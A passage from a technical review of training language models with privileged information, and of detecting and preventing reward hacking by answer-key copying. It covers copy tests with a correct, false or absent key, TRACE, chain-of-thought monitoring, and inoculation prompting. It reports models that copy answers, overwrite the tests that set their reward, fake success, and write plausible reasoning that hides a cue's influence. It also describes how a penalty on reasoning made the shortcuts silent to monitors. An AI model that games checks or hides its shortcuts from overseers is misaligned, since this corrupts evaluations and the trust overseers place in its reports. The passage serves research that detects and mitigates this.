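| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning, then RL | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| RL with a penalty for departing from the informed teacher | 37.5% | 27.3% |
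| π-Distill, student objective only | 40.7% | 31.1% |
| π-Distill, both objectives | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, teacher objective only | 44.1% | 29.7% |

Training only the teacher improved the student too, because they share weights. This approach failed when z contained only the names of the tools the stronger model had used. In that case, the teacher and student became almost identical early in training, and the teacher learned to ignore z. Training only the student failed when the teacher couldn't yet use z and did worse with it than without it. Using both objectives was the safest choice, coming last in only one of 16 settings.

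Penaloza and colleagues also noticed that the teacher and student consistently differed very widely on a few words referring to z, such as "hint". Penalising these words had little effect on the final scores. A student's references to z can therefore be a poor guide to whether its training has helped.

### What to show the teacher

Developers can also change z instead of the training method. The controlled comparisons described earlier, mostly in mathematics, found small or inconsistent differences between using answers, plans and full solutions as z. The choice of z matters far more in tasks with many steps. Kaijian Zou and colleagues compared 16 versions of z on household tasks (ALFWorld), tasks in simulated phone apps (AppWorld) and retail customer service (τ²-Bench) in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*.

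Some versions were records of a successful run by a stronger model, with or without its observations and reasoning. Others were hints written from such runs. A summary briefly described the solution, a "skill" added an analysis of mistakes and a reusable strategy, and a checklist gave the requirements that a failed attempt had missed. The table shows success rates for two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, with z from GLM-5.2.

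| What the teacher saw | ALFWorld, instruction-tuned | AppWorld, instruction-tuned | τ²-Bench, instruction-tuned | ALFWorld, thinking | AppWorld, thinking | τ²-Bench, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 10.4 | 7.8 | 36.7 | 47.0 | 4.7 | 62.6 |
| Actions | 71.7 | 27.2 | 44.2 | 78.8 | 9.8 | 61.9 |
| Actions and observations | 86.9 | 29.7 | 44.5 | 92.1 | 13.2 | 46.9 |
| Actions, observations and reasoning | 87.9 | 29.9 | 49.1 | 91.0 | 11.9 | 51.5 |
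| Skill | 70.4 | 15.6 | 44.2 | 87.8 | 6.8 | 66.1 |
| Summary | 68.2 | 14.9 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 5.9 | 62.4 |
| Checklist | 52.3 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 81.1 | 5.5 | 65.3 |

Detailed records usually work better than hints. The clear exception is the thinking model on customer service, which was already good at the task. Skills raised its score by 3.5 points, while a record with observations lowered it by almost 16.

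How well hints work also depends heavily on which model writes them. When Qwen3.7-Plus wrote the summaries instead of GLM-5.2, the instruction-tuned model's score on ALFWorld fell from 68.2 to 32.2. The same switch for full records lowered the score by less than two points. Records may therefore work better partly because they skip summarization, which can lose useful information.

The content of z mattered in these tasks. The instruction-tuned model scored 87.9 per cent on ALFWorld with the right task's record, 34.8 with the record of a different household task, and 5.4 with a record from another benchmark. In mathematics, by contrast, Shrestha and Tessier found that another problem's solution can work better than the correct one. The results may differ because their model could already write mathematical solutions, while the household agent still had to learn how its environment worked,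 which even the wrong household record partly shows.

Penaloza and colleagues found that the best z also depends on the training method. When the student learned from the teacher's attempts, a list of only the tool names often worked best, because it kept those attempts close to what the student would have generated. But when the student generated the attempts itself, the full list of calls with their arguments was usually better.

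### Does the student have to be able to reconstruct it?

The evidence is mixed for Robert and Qader's rule that the student must be able to reconstruct z. LEAP's least cautious teacher seems to confirm it, but Zou and colleagues trained models very successfully on the same benchmark using detailed records that also revealed where everything was.

A likely explanation is that the two methods teach the student different things. LEAP's student learned to write the teacher's reasons, which included facts the student couldn't know. In self-distillation, the student can also pick up references to z, but it doesn't train on whole sentences that depend on hidden facts.

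A student can also recover from a wrong guess in a household search, whereas in the four-door problem a wrong guess ended the episode. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of five cabinets, a student that imitates the averaged teacher opens one at random. If that cabinet is empty, the student sees this and chooses among the other four. It has to open three cabinets on average to find the mug, and no search can do better.

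The reconstruction rule is too strict if it applies to everything in z. A student can't infer which cabinet holds the mug, but it can learn from many records that mugs are usually in cabinets, and what to do after finding one. The rule works better when applied to the behaviour the teacher encourages, averaged over the cases the student can't tell apart. It also does little to limit the length of z. "The mug is in cabinet 4" is a short hint that the student can't reconstruct, while a long record may consist mostly of things the student could have worked out.

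### Why a successful teacher can be a poor one

As the household tasks showed earlier, a model may succeed with z in its prompt only because it can readily reuse z. Zou and colleagues call the gain in success from adding z to the prompt "utility", and they built a version of ALFWorld to show how misleading it can be. In this version, completing a task reveals a passcode, and the grader checks only the passcode. The untrained model succeeded 98.1 per cent of the time with the passcode in its prompt, but training a student with a teacher that saw only the passcode produced no improvement.

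They then changed one part of z at a time. Replacing the correct code in a full record with a false one changed utility by 25 points but hardly affected the trained student. Keeping the correct code but replacing the rest of the record with another task's nearly halved the student's success.

A useful teacher should lower the probability of the student's mistakes more than that of its other choices. Zou and colleagues had another model mark up to two mistaken steps in each failed attempt. For step j of an attempt, they averaged over its tokens

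$$d_j=\operatorname{mean}_{n\in j}\ \max\!\left\{0,\ \log\frac{\pi(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})}{\pi_T(y_n\mid x,z,y_{<n})}\right\},$$

which counts only tokens that the teacher finds less likely than the student does. They subtracted the average value at the same step number in other attempts at the same task. Suppose the teacher lowers a mistaken token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, and an ordinary token's from 0.5 to 0.4. The values are 1.61 and 0.22, so the difference is 1.39.

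This error-step measure correlated positively with the student's final score in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though in one the correlation was only 0.10. The correlations for utility ranged from −0.56 to 0.96. A simpler measure, the average size of the teacher's changes, had correlations of at least 0.65 in eight combinations but −0.84 in the ninth, the thinking model on customer service. The record with observations, which lowered that model's score by almost 16 points, had a negative error-step value, meaning that the teacher discouraged the mistakes slightly less than the other steps.

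The researchers also used the error-step measure to choose a z for each task. This helped most when some candidates came from failed attempts, because these candidates can change the teacher's predictions a lot without pointing at the mistakes. It did no better than a random choice when every candidate was a successful run by the same strong model.

### Critiques and feedback

A worked solution may do little to identify the student's mistakes. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) marks the first error in wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. It then measures how much z changes the teacher's predictions just after the error, compared with error-free parts of the same answer, and subtracts the effect of similar text written for another problem.

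For Qwen3-1.7B, a reference solution changed the predictions no more than usual on the puzzles (0.17 standard deviations below normal) and only slightly more on the easier mathematics problems (0.14 above). With a critique from GPT-5.2 that quoted the faulty sentences, the change rose to 0.75 standard deviations above normal on the puzzles and 0.99 on the mathematics problems. The reference-based signal, averaged over whole answers, also did not distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same problem.

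Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error takes reasoning, because it requires comparing the answer with the solution. A teacher that only scores tokens never writes out this comparison, so a critic writes it first and the teacher then uses it. The critic, GPT-5.2, saw the same reference solution as the teacher and no extra reference material, but it is a much stronger model.

Critiques may also counteract the loss of checking. On the logic puzzles, when the teacher was given a critique, its preferred next token became a word such as "wait" or "actually" at 23.9 per cent of positions after an error and 7.7 per cent after correct sentences, so it encouraged reconsideration mainly where the student needed it. When the teacher was given the reference solution instead, the figure was 4.9 per cent in both places.

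These measurements cover only the teacher's advice, and better advice may not produce a better student. The advantage also shrinks when the model writes its own critiques. GPT-5.2 located an error in 57 to 67 per cent of the wrong answers, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20 per cent. Qwen3-1.7B's own critiques produced shifts of only 0.16 and 0.25. A developer may therefore need a stronger model to write the critiques, even though self-distillation was supposed to remove that need. Feedback from the environment can replace the stronger model when it identifies the mistake, as SDPO's error messages sometimes do. If the message is only "wrong answer", the teacher still has to find the mistake itself.

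### Withdrawing the help

Help that is useful early in training can be removed before training ends. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes R3, a method that gives the student most of a correct solution and rewards it for finishing the rest. As training continues, the student starts from earlier points in the solution. If a solution has ten steps and the student gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts from the start, but half the time from the last step, which is often enough to learn from the reward. With Llama 2 7B, R3 beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points over eight reasoning tasks.

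AdaBack, introduced in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the help for each problem. It reveals more of the solution when the student has been failing and less when the student has been succeeding. Both methods put z in the student's own prompt, where the student could copy it. But they reveal the beginning of the solution, so the student still has to produce the end, and it can't rely on the given part for long if that part keeps shrinking.

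In self-distillation, a developer can instead give the teacher's signal less weight. Zou and colleagues combined this signal with GRPO in various proportions. On ALFWorld, giving the teacher a weight of 1 per cent raised the success score to 95.1, from 85.0 with GRPO alone. The score also rose from 48.3 to 55.0 on customer service, but the gain on AppWorld was smaller, from 42.9 to 43.9.

With a weight of 10 per cent, the teacher sped up early learning on ALFWorld, but progress stopped or reversed after one pass through the training tasks, while a student trained with GRPO alone kept improving. The researchers recommend reducing or removing the teacher's weight once its benefit levels off. Success on the training tasks doesn't reliably show when that happens. On AppWorld, which has only 90 training tasks, a student trained with the same weight solved nearly all of them but only 39 per cent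 of the test tasks.

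## Removing answer keys and testing for copying

Designers could fix the network that braked only when its brake light was on by hiding the light from it, or by having an expert label the correct actions for the situations it drove into, as in DAgger. Developers of language models can use similar versions of both fixes, but neither carries over completely.

Language models are commonly trained on their own outputs, in both OPSD and reinforcement learning. This corrects drift, because the student gets feedback on the mistakes it makes, but it doesn't correct a bias in the feedback. DAgger worked for the driving network because the expert's labels were right about when to brake. No matter whose text the model trains on, a reward that checks only the final answer doesn't discourage copying, and a teacher with access to the solution still has that access when it gives feedback.

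Masking a cue works when developers can find it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained a model that copied answers disguised as problem IDs, and deleting the IDs would have prevented this. A bug fix is harder to hide because copies may be in the project's history, in leftover files and on the web. OREO hides random objects in an image so that developers don't have to find the cue, but removing a random phrase from a mathematics problem usually changes the problem.

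The answer can also be stored in the model's weights, and masking the prompt doesn't remove it from there. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on problems that overlapped with a model's earlier training data. After this training, the model still seemed to work out about half of its answers, but for the rest it seemed to retrieve the answer first and then write reasoning to fit.

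### A test with a correct key, a false key and no key

De Haan and colleagues found the real causes of an expert's actions by changing what the student could see. The same kind of intervention can test whether a language model is copying, even when it can't stop the copying.

The tester chooses problems that have one short answer and writes three versions of each prompt: one with the correct key, one with a false key in the same place and format, and one with no key. The false answer should be plausible, such as the result of a common mistake. The model answers every version, ideally several times. For each version, the tester counts the correct answers and the answers that match the false key. This includes the version with no key, because the model sometimes gives a plausible wrong answer without having seen it.

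The table shows invented results for five models on 100 problems. Without a key, each model gives the false answer on two problems by chance.

| Invented model | Correct with the correct key | Correct with no key | Correct with the false key | Matches with the false key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the key | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| Always copies | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Always copies and can solve little alone | 100 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
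| Copies only when stuck | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Checks the key before using it | 85 | 60 | 60 | 2 |

The two models that always copy look identical whenever a key is present. Only the test without a key shows that one of them would be far more useful in practice. If the weaker one could solve 60 problems before training, it has lost ability as well as learned to copy.

The model that checks the key answers 25 more problems correctly with the key's help. These are problems where it can recognise the right answer but not find it, as when someone checks a proposed solution by substituting it into an equation. The model still rejects false answers, at least when they are as easy to detect as those in the test.

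With a false key, this model and the one that copies when stuck both get 60 right, so distinguishing them requires counting the answers that match the false key. Some published definitions ignore these matches. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer as cheating if it is correct with the correct hint but wrong with a false one. By that rule, all 25 of the checking model's extra answers would count as cheating, although it copied none of them blindly.

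Another common measure has the opposite weakness. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) takes the questions a model answers correctly without a cue and counts how often a cue makes it switch to the wrong answer. This isolates the damage the cue does. However, a model that copies only when stuck would score zero, because the measure leaves out the problems it gets stuck on. Those are also the problems where copying adds the most reward.

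The way a prompt presents the answer key may also affect how often models follow it. *Lie to Me* uses six types of hint, including an answer key in the question's metadata and a statement that the answer came from unauthorised access to a database. Every hint for a given question points to the same wrong answer, so any difference in how often models follow them must come from the presentation. For a coding agent, a tester could plant a faulty fix in the project's history and check whether the agent submits it.

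### Cutting the reasoning short

A false key is useful only if the tester knows where the model gets its answers. Wang, Joshi and colleagues designed TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) for cases where the source is unknown. It relies on copying being quicker than solving.

The tester cuts off the model's reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately. On mathematics problems, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut and recorded the share that earned the reward. The score is the area under the curve of this share plotted against the percentage of reasoning kept.

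Suppose a model succeeds 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100 per cent of the time when given 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its reasoning. It would score about 0.98, because the reasoning contributes almost nothing. A model with success rates of 10, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent at the same points would score 0.34. TRACE flags a response as cheating if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

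TRACE keeps the answer key in the prompt throughout and measures whether the model can answer without the text. Shen and colleagues hid the key before asking for an early answer, to measure whether the early text revealed the answer.

On the mathematics problems with disguised answers, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In the programming version, TRACE scored about 0.6, still far above the monitor. TRACE also scored above 0.8 when only a quarter of the problems, all from one source, contained the answer. The researchers then sorted the responses into two groups by score. They asked a language model to compare the groups and look for a loophole, and it correctly identified the ID numbers as the loophole.

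TRACE did less well in later tests by Wang, Pham and colleagues. Its F1 score was about 60 per cent on programming problems. On mathematics, it reached at most 53 per cent in the early steps of training, before copying became dominant. Their own method calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make a piece of reasoning more likely, then sorts responses into two groups by these changes. A strong language model inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the cheating. This scored about 80 per cent on programming, and fine-tuning on responses that the method judged honest reduced cheating. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and it became less accurate once over 90 per cent of responses involved cheating.

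An early answer can also come from an easy problem or a good first guess rather than copying. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's final answer can be predicted from its internal activations before it writes any reasoning, and that altering those activations can change the answer. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model writing training data stated the correct answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7 per cent of the time when it had seen the answer and 36.5 per cent of the time when it had not. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest calibrating TRACE on problems known to contain no key.

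They also advise against assuming that penalizing high TRACE scores would stop the copying. They expect a penalized model to learn to copy in a way that becomes visible only with its full reasoning.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a small Llama model that chose option E on a multiple-choice problem. When the prompt hinted at the correct option, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint and contained nothing to make a reader suspicious.

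Automatic measures of whether reasoning is faithful can be less reliable than a human reader. One measure is how much the probability of the final answer changes when steps are removed from the reasoning, on the theory that steps the model used should matter more. Angdembay and colleagues compared this measure with human judgements and found that it ranked faithful reasoning below unfaithful reasoning more often than not. They suggest that a model that has solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while one that is justifying a given answer depends more on what it has written.

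GPT-4o-mini did better when asked to judge the reasoning directly. Its AUROC was 0.83 when the final answer was correct but 0.68 when the answer was wrong. Copied answers are wrong in a test with a false key, so a match with the key is much better evidence of copying than how the explanation reads.

Cheating can also be hard to detect from a record of an agent's actions. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's actions and the score, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model missed 65 per cent of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5 per cent of the honest ones. Comparing runs seems to help. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 45 per cent of cheating runs when it saw each run alone and 63 per cent when it saw several together.

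A model's reasoning reveals more about its use of a shortcut when the shortcut takes work, as METR found with its clues. Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced a plain hint such as "12" with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn to exploit these hints, but their reward eventually came close to the maximum. The 72-billion-parameter monitor detected the models that had to do a calculation much more easily than those that could copy a number.

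Training can weaken even this evidence. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 per cent, but features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

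If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring only the terms in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the frequency of such terms stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained useful for catching cheating but had become much less useful for showing that no cheating had occurred.

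### Keeping the key out

If the environment contains no answer key, the model can't learn to look one up there. For a coding task, removing the answer key means removing later changes from the project's history, deleting leftover builds and caches, and blocking web pages that contain the fix. The hidden tests and their expected outputs should be on a separate system that the model can't reach. That system should also run the tests, because the model may otherwise tamper with them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes an environment in which Qwen3-4B could overwrite the tests that determined its reward.

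Auditors need to inspect the environment as well as the agent's behaviour. Otherwise, an environment may look clean only because no agent has found the answer key yet. *BenchShield* uses the task configuration to see whether cheating was possible, the grader's source code to see which attempts could affect the score, and the grading record to see whether any did.

Text written by someone who knows the answer needs a different check. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses hints from a model trained on examples written with the correct answers in view. To test whether the hints leaked answers, the researchers trained one classifier on the answer options alone and another on the options plus the hint. Neither classifier was given the question, so if the second did better, the hints were leaking answers. The researchers concluded that their hints did not give answers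 away.

A developer can also withhold the answer key from the model that writes the training data. In the comparison of data written with and without access to the answer, student models scored lower when trained on data written with access. The reasoning in that data was shorter, but the students trained on it wrote longer reasoning in the test.

### Telling the model not to look

When developers can't remove every answer key, they can forbid the model to use those that remain, with uneven results. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on two of its earlier models, gives figures for tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

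| Model | Coding, no instruction | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use, neutral prompt | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling Mythos Preview not to cheat reduced its cheating on both kinds of task, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the computer-use tasks when given the same instruction. These tasks tempt a model to fake success, so they don't directly measure whether it would read a forbidden answer key.

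Forbidding a shortcut during training can backfire if taking it still increases the reward. A model that obeys gets less reward than one that doesn't, so training reinforces disobedience. Such an instruction is safer after training, when there is no reward, or in training that reliably detects violations.

### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not its prompt contains a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is B. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The first version shows the model the cue and fine-tunes it to repeat the answer it gave without the cue. The second makes the model's internal activations similar with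 and without the cue, and the third does the same for its attention patterns. The fourth, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued option about as often with the cue as without it.

All four made the models less likely to follow wrong cues of the kind used in training. On Gemma, the reductions ranged from about half to more than three-quarters, and on Llama, rate matching removed nearly all of this behaviour. The effect on other kinds of cue was weaker.

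The effect of matching Llama's activations also depended on where the cue was. In training, every cue came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues compared cues that had originally been about equally influential, matching removed 82 per cent of cue-following if the cue came before the answer options, but 17 per cent if it came after them. The mechanism that carried cues to the answer was still there. Resetting a few attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) to the values they had without the cue corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 per cent.

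Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones, which is unsurprising because a model can satisfy all four training objectives by ignoring the cue. When Gupta and colleagues made the fine-tuning targets depend on whether the cue was right, they mostly weakened the whole effect. Ignoring correct cues is a problem when the cue is a user's valid correction, but it is what the developer wants when the cue is an answer key the model isn't supposed to use.

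The experiments don't show how well consistency training would work against an answer key that earns reward. About 80 per cent of the training cues were wrong, whereas a leaked answer key is usually right, and reinforcement learning would keep rewarding the model for using it. Consistency training also needs prompts with and without the cue, so the developer has to know what the cue is.

The models in this comparison answered with a single letter, so the results don't show what happens to written reasoning. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) proposed rate matching partly to avoid teaching models to hide a cue's influence. The method's reward depends on which option the model chooses, so it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, unlike the penalty in Google's training run.

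### Allowing the shortcut during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer uses training prompts that ask for a shortcut instead of forbidding it, then removes the request when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will learn to take the shortcut only when asked.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that returned the expected output for a visible test but failed on other inputs. The model learned to do the same. They then repeated the training with instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" added to the prompts. All four instructions they tried reduced cheating when the model was tested, and two of them produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Although every training example was a cheat, the model could still learn syntax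 and how to follow the format from them.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of a misleading cue, Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Vaguer instructions worked less well, and naming the wrong feature worked much less well, so here too it helps to know what the cue is.

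Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning changes a model less when the model already gives the training text a high probability. Fine-tuning raises the score of each token in the training text in proportion to one minus that token's current probability. If a model would cheat with probability 0.05, a cheating example raises the score in proportion to 0.95. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 0.8, the increase is in proportion to only 0.2, so the weights change less. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions which produced more of the behaviour before training usually gave better protection. But it can't be the whole explanation, because inoculation also worked on Qwen2-7B, which didn't cheat under any of the instructions before training.

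*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research that attributes part of inoculation's benefit to having any fixed prompt during training that is absent when the model is used. The instruction's meaning must matter too, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse than requests to cheat. Exact wording can also matter. In an experiment on agreeing with users' mistakes, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made inoculation much less effective.

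Inoculation is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own examples and the instruction can lead it to cheat more. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a prompt that includes "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and describes reward hacking as helpful. The sentence about a loophole in the training prompts of *Countdown-Code* was a form of inoculation, but deleting it almost stopped the cheating. A model that cheats on nearly every training problem gets little practice at solving them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes the protection in reinforcement learning as only partial, though Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

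The model can also still take the shortcut, and something other than the original instruction may trigger it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that statements similar in form to the training instruction can bring the bad behaviour back, even when they mean the opposite. A later instruction not to use the answer key might therefore cause the model to use it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise argues that common interventions can leave bad behaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it.

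Researchers have proposed several ways to narrow the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in clean examples without the instruction. A related method adds a password to the instruction, and developers can then block that password when the model is in use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* uses an invented word for the same purpose. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training prompts with the kind of evaluation that applies, so the model might learn to behave better when the label indicates stricter checking. This method has been tested in only two small trials.

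An inoculated model can pass an ordinary test and still be able to use the shortcut. The test should therefore pair false answer keys with prompts that resemble the training instruction, including some that forbid the shortcut.
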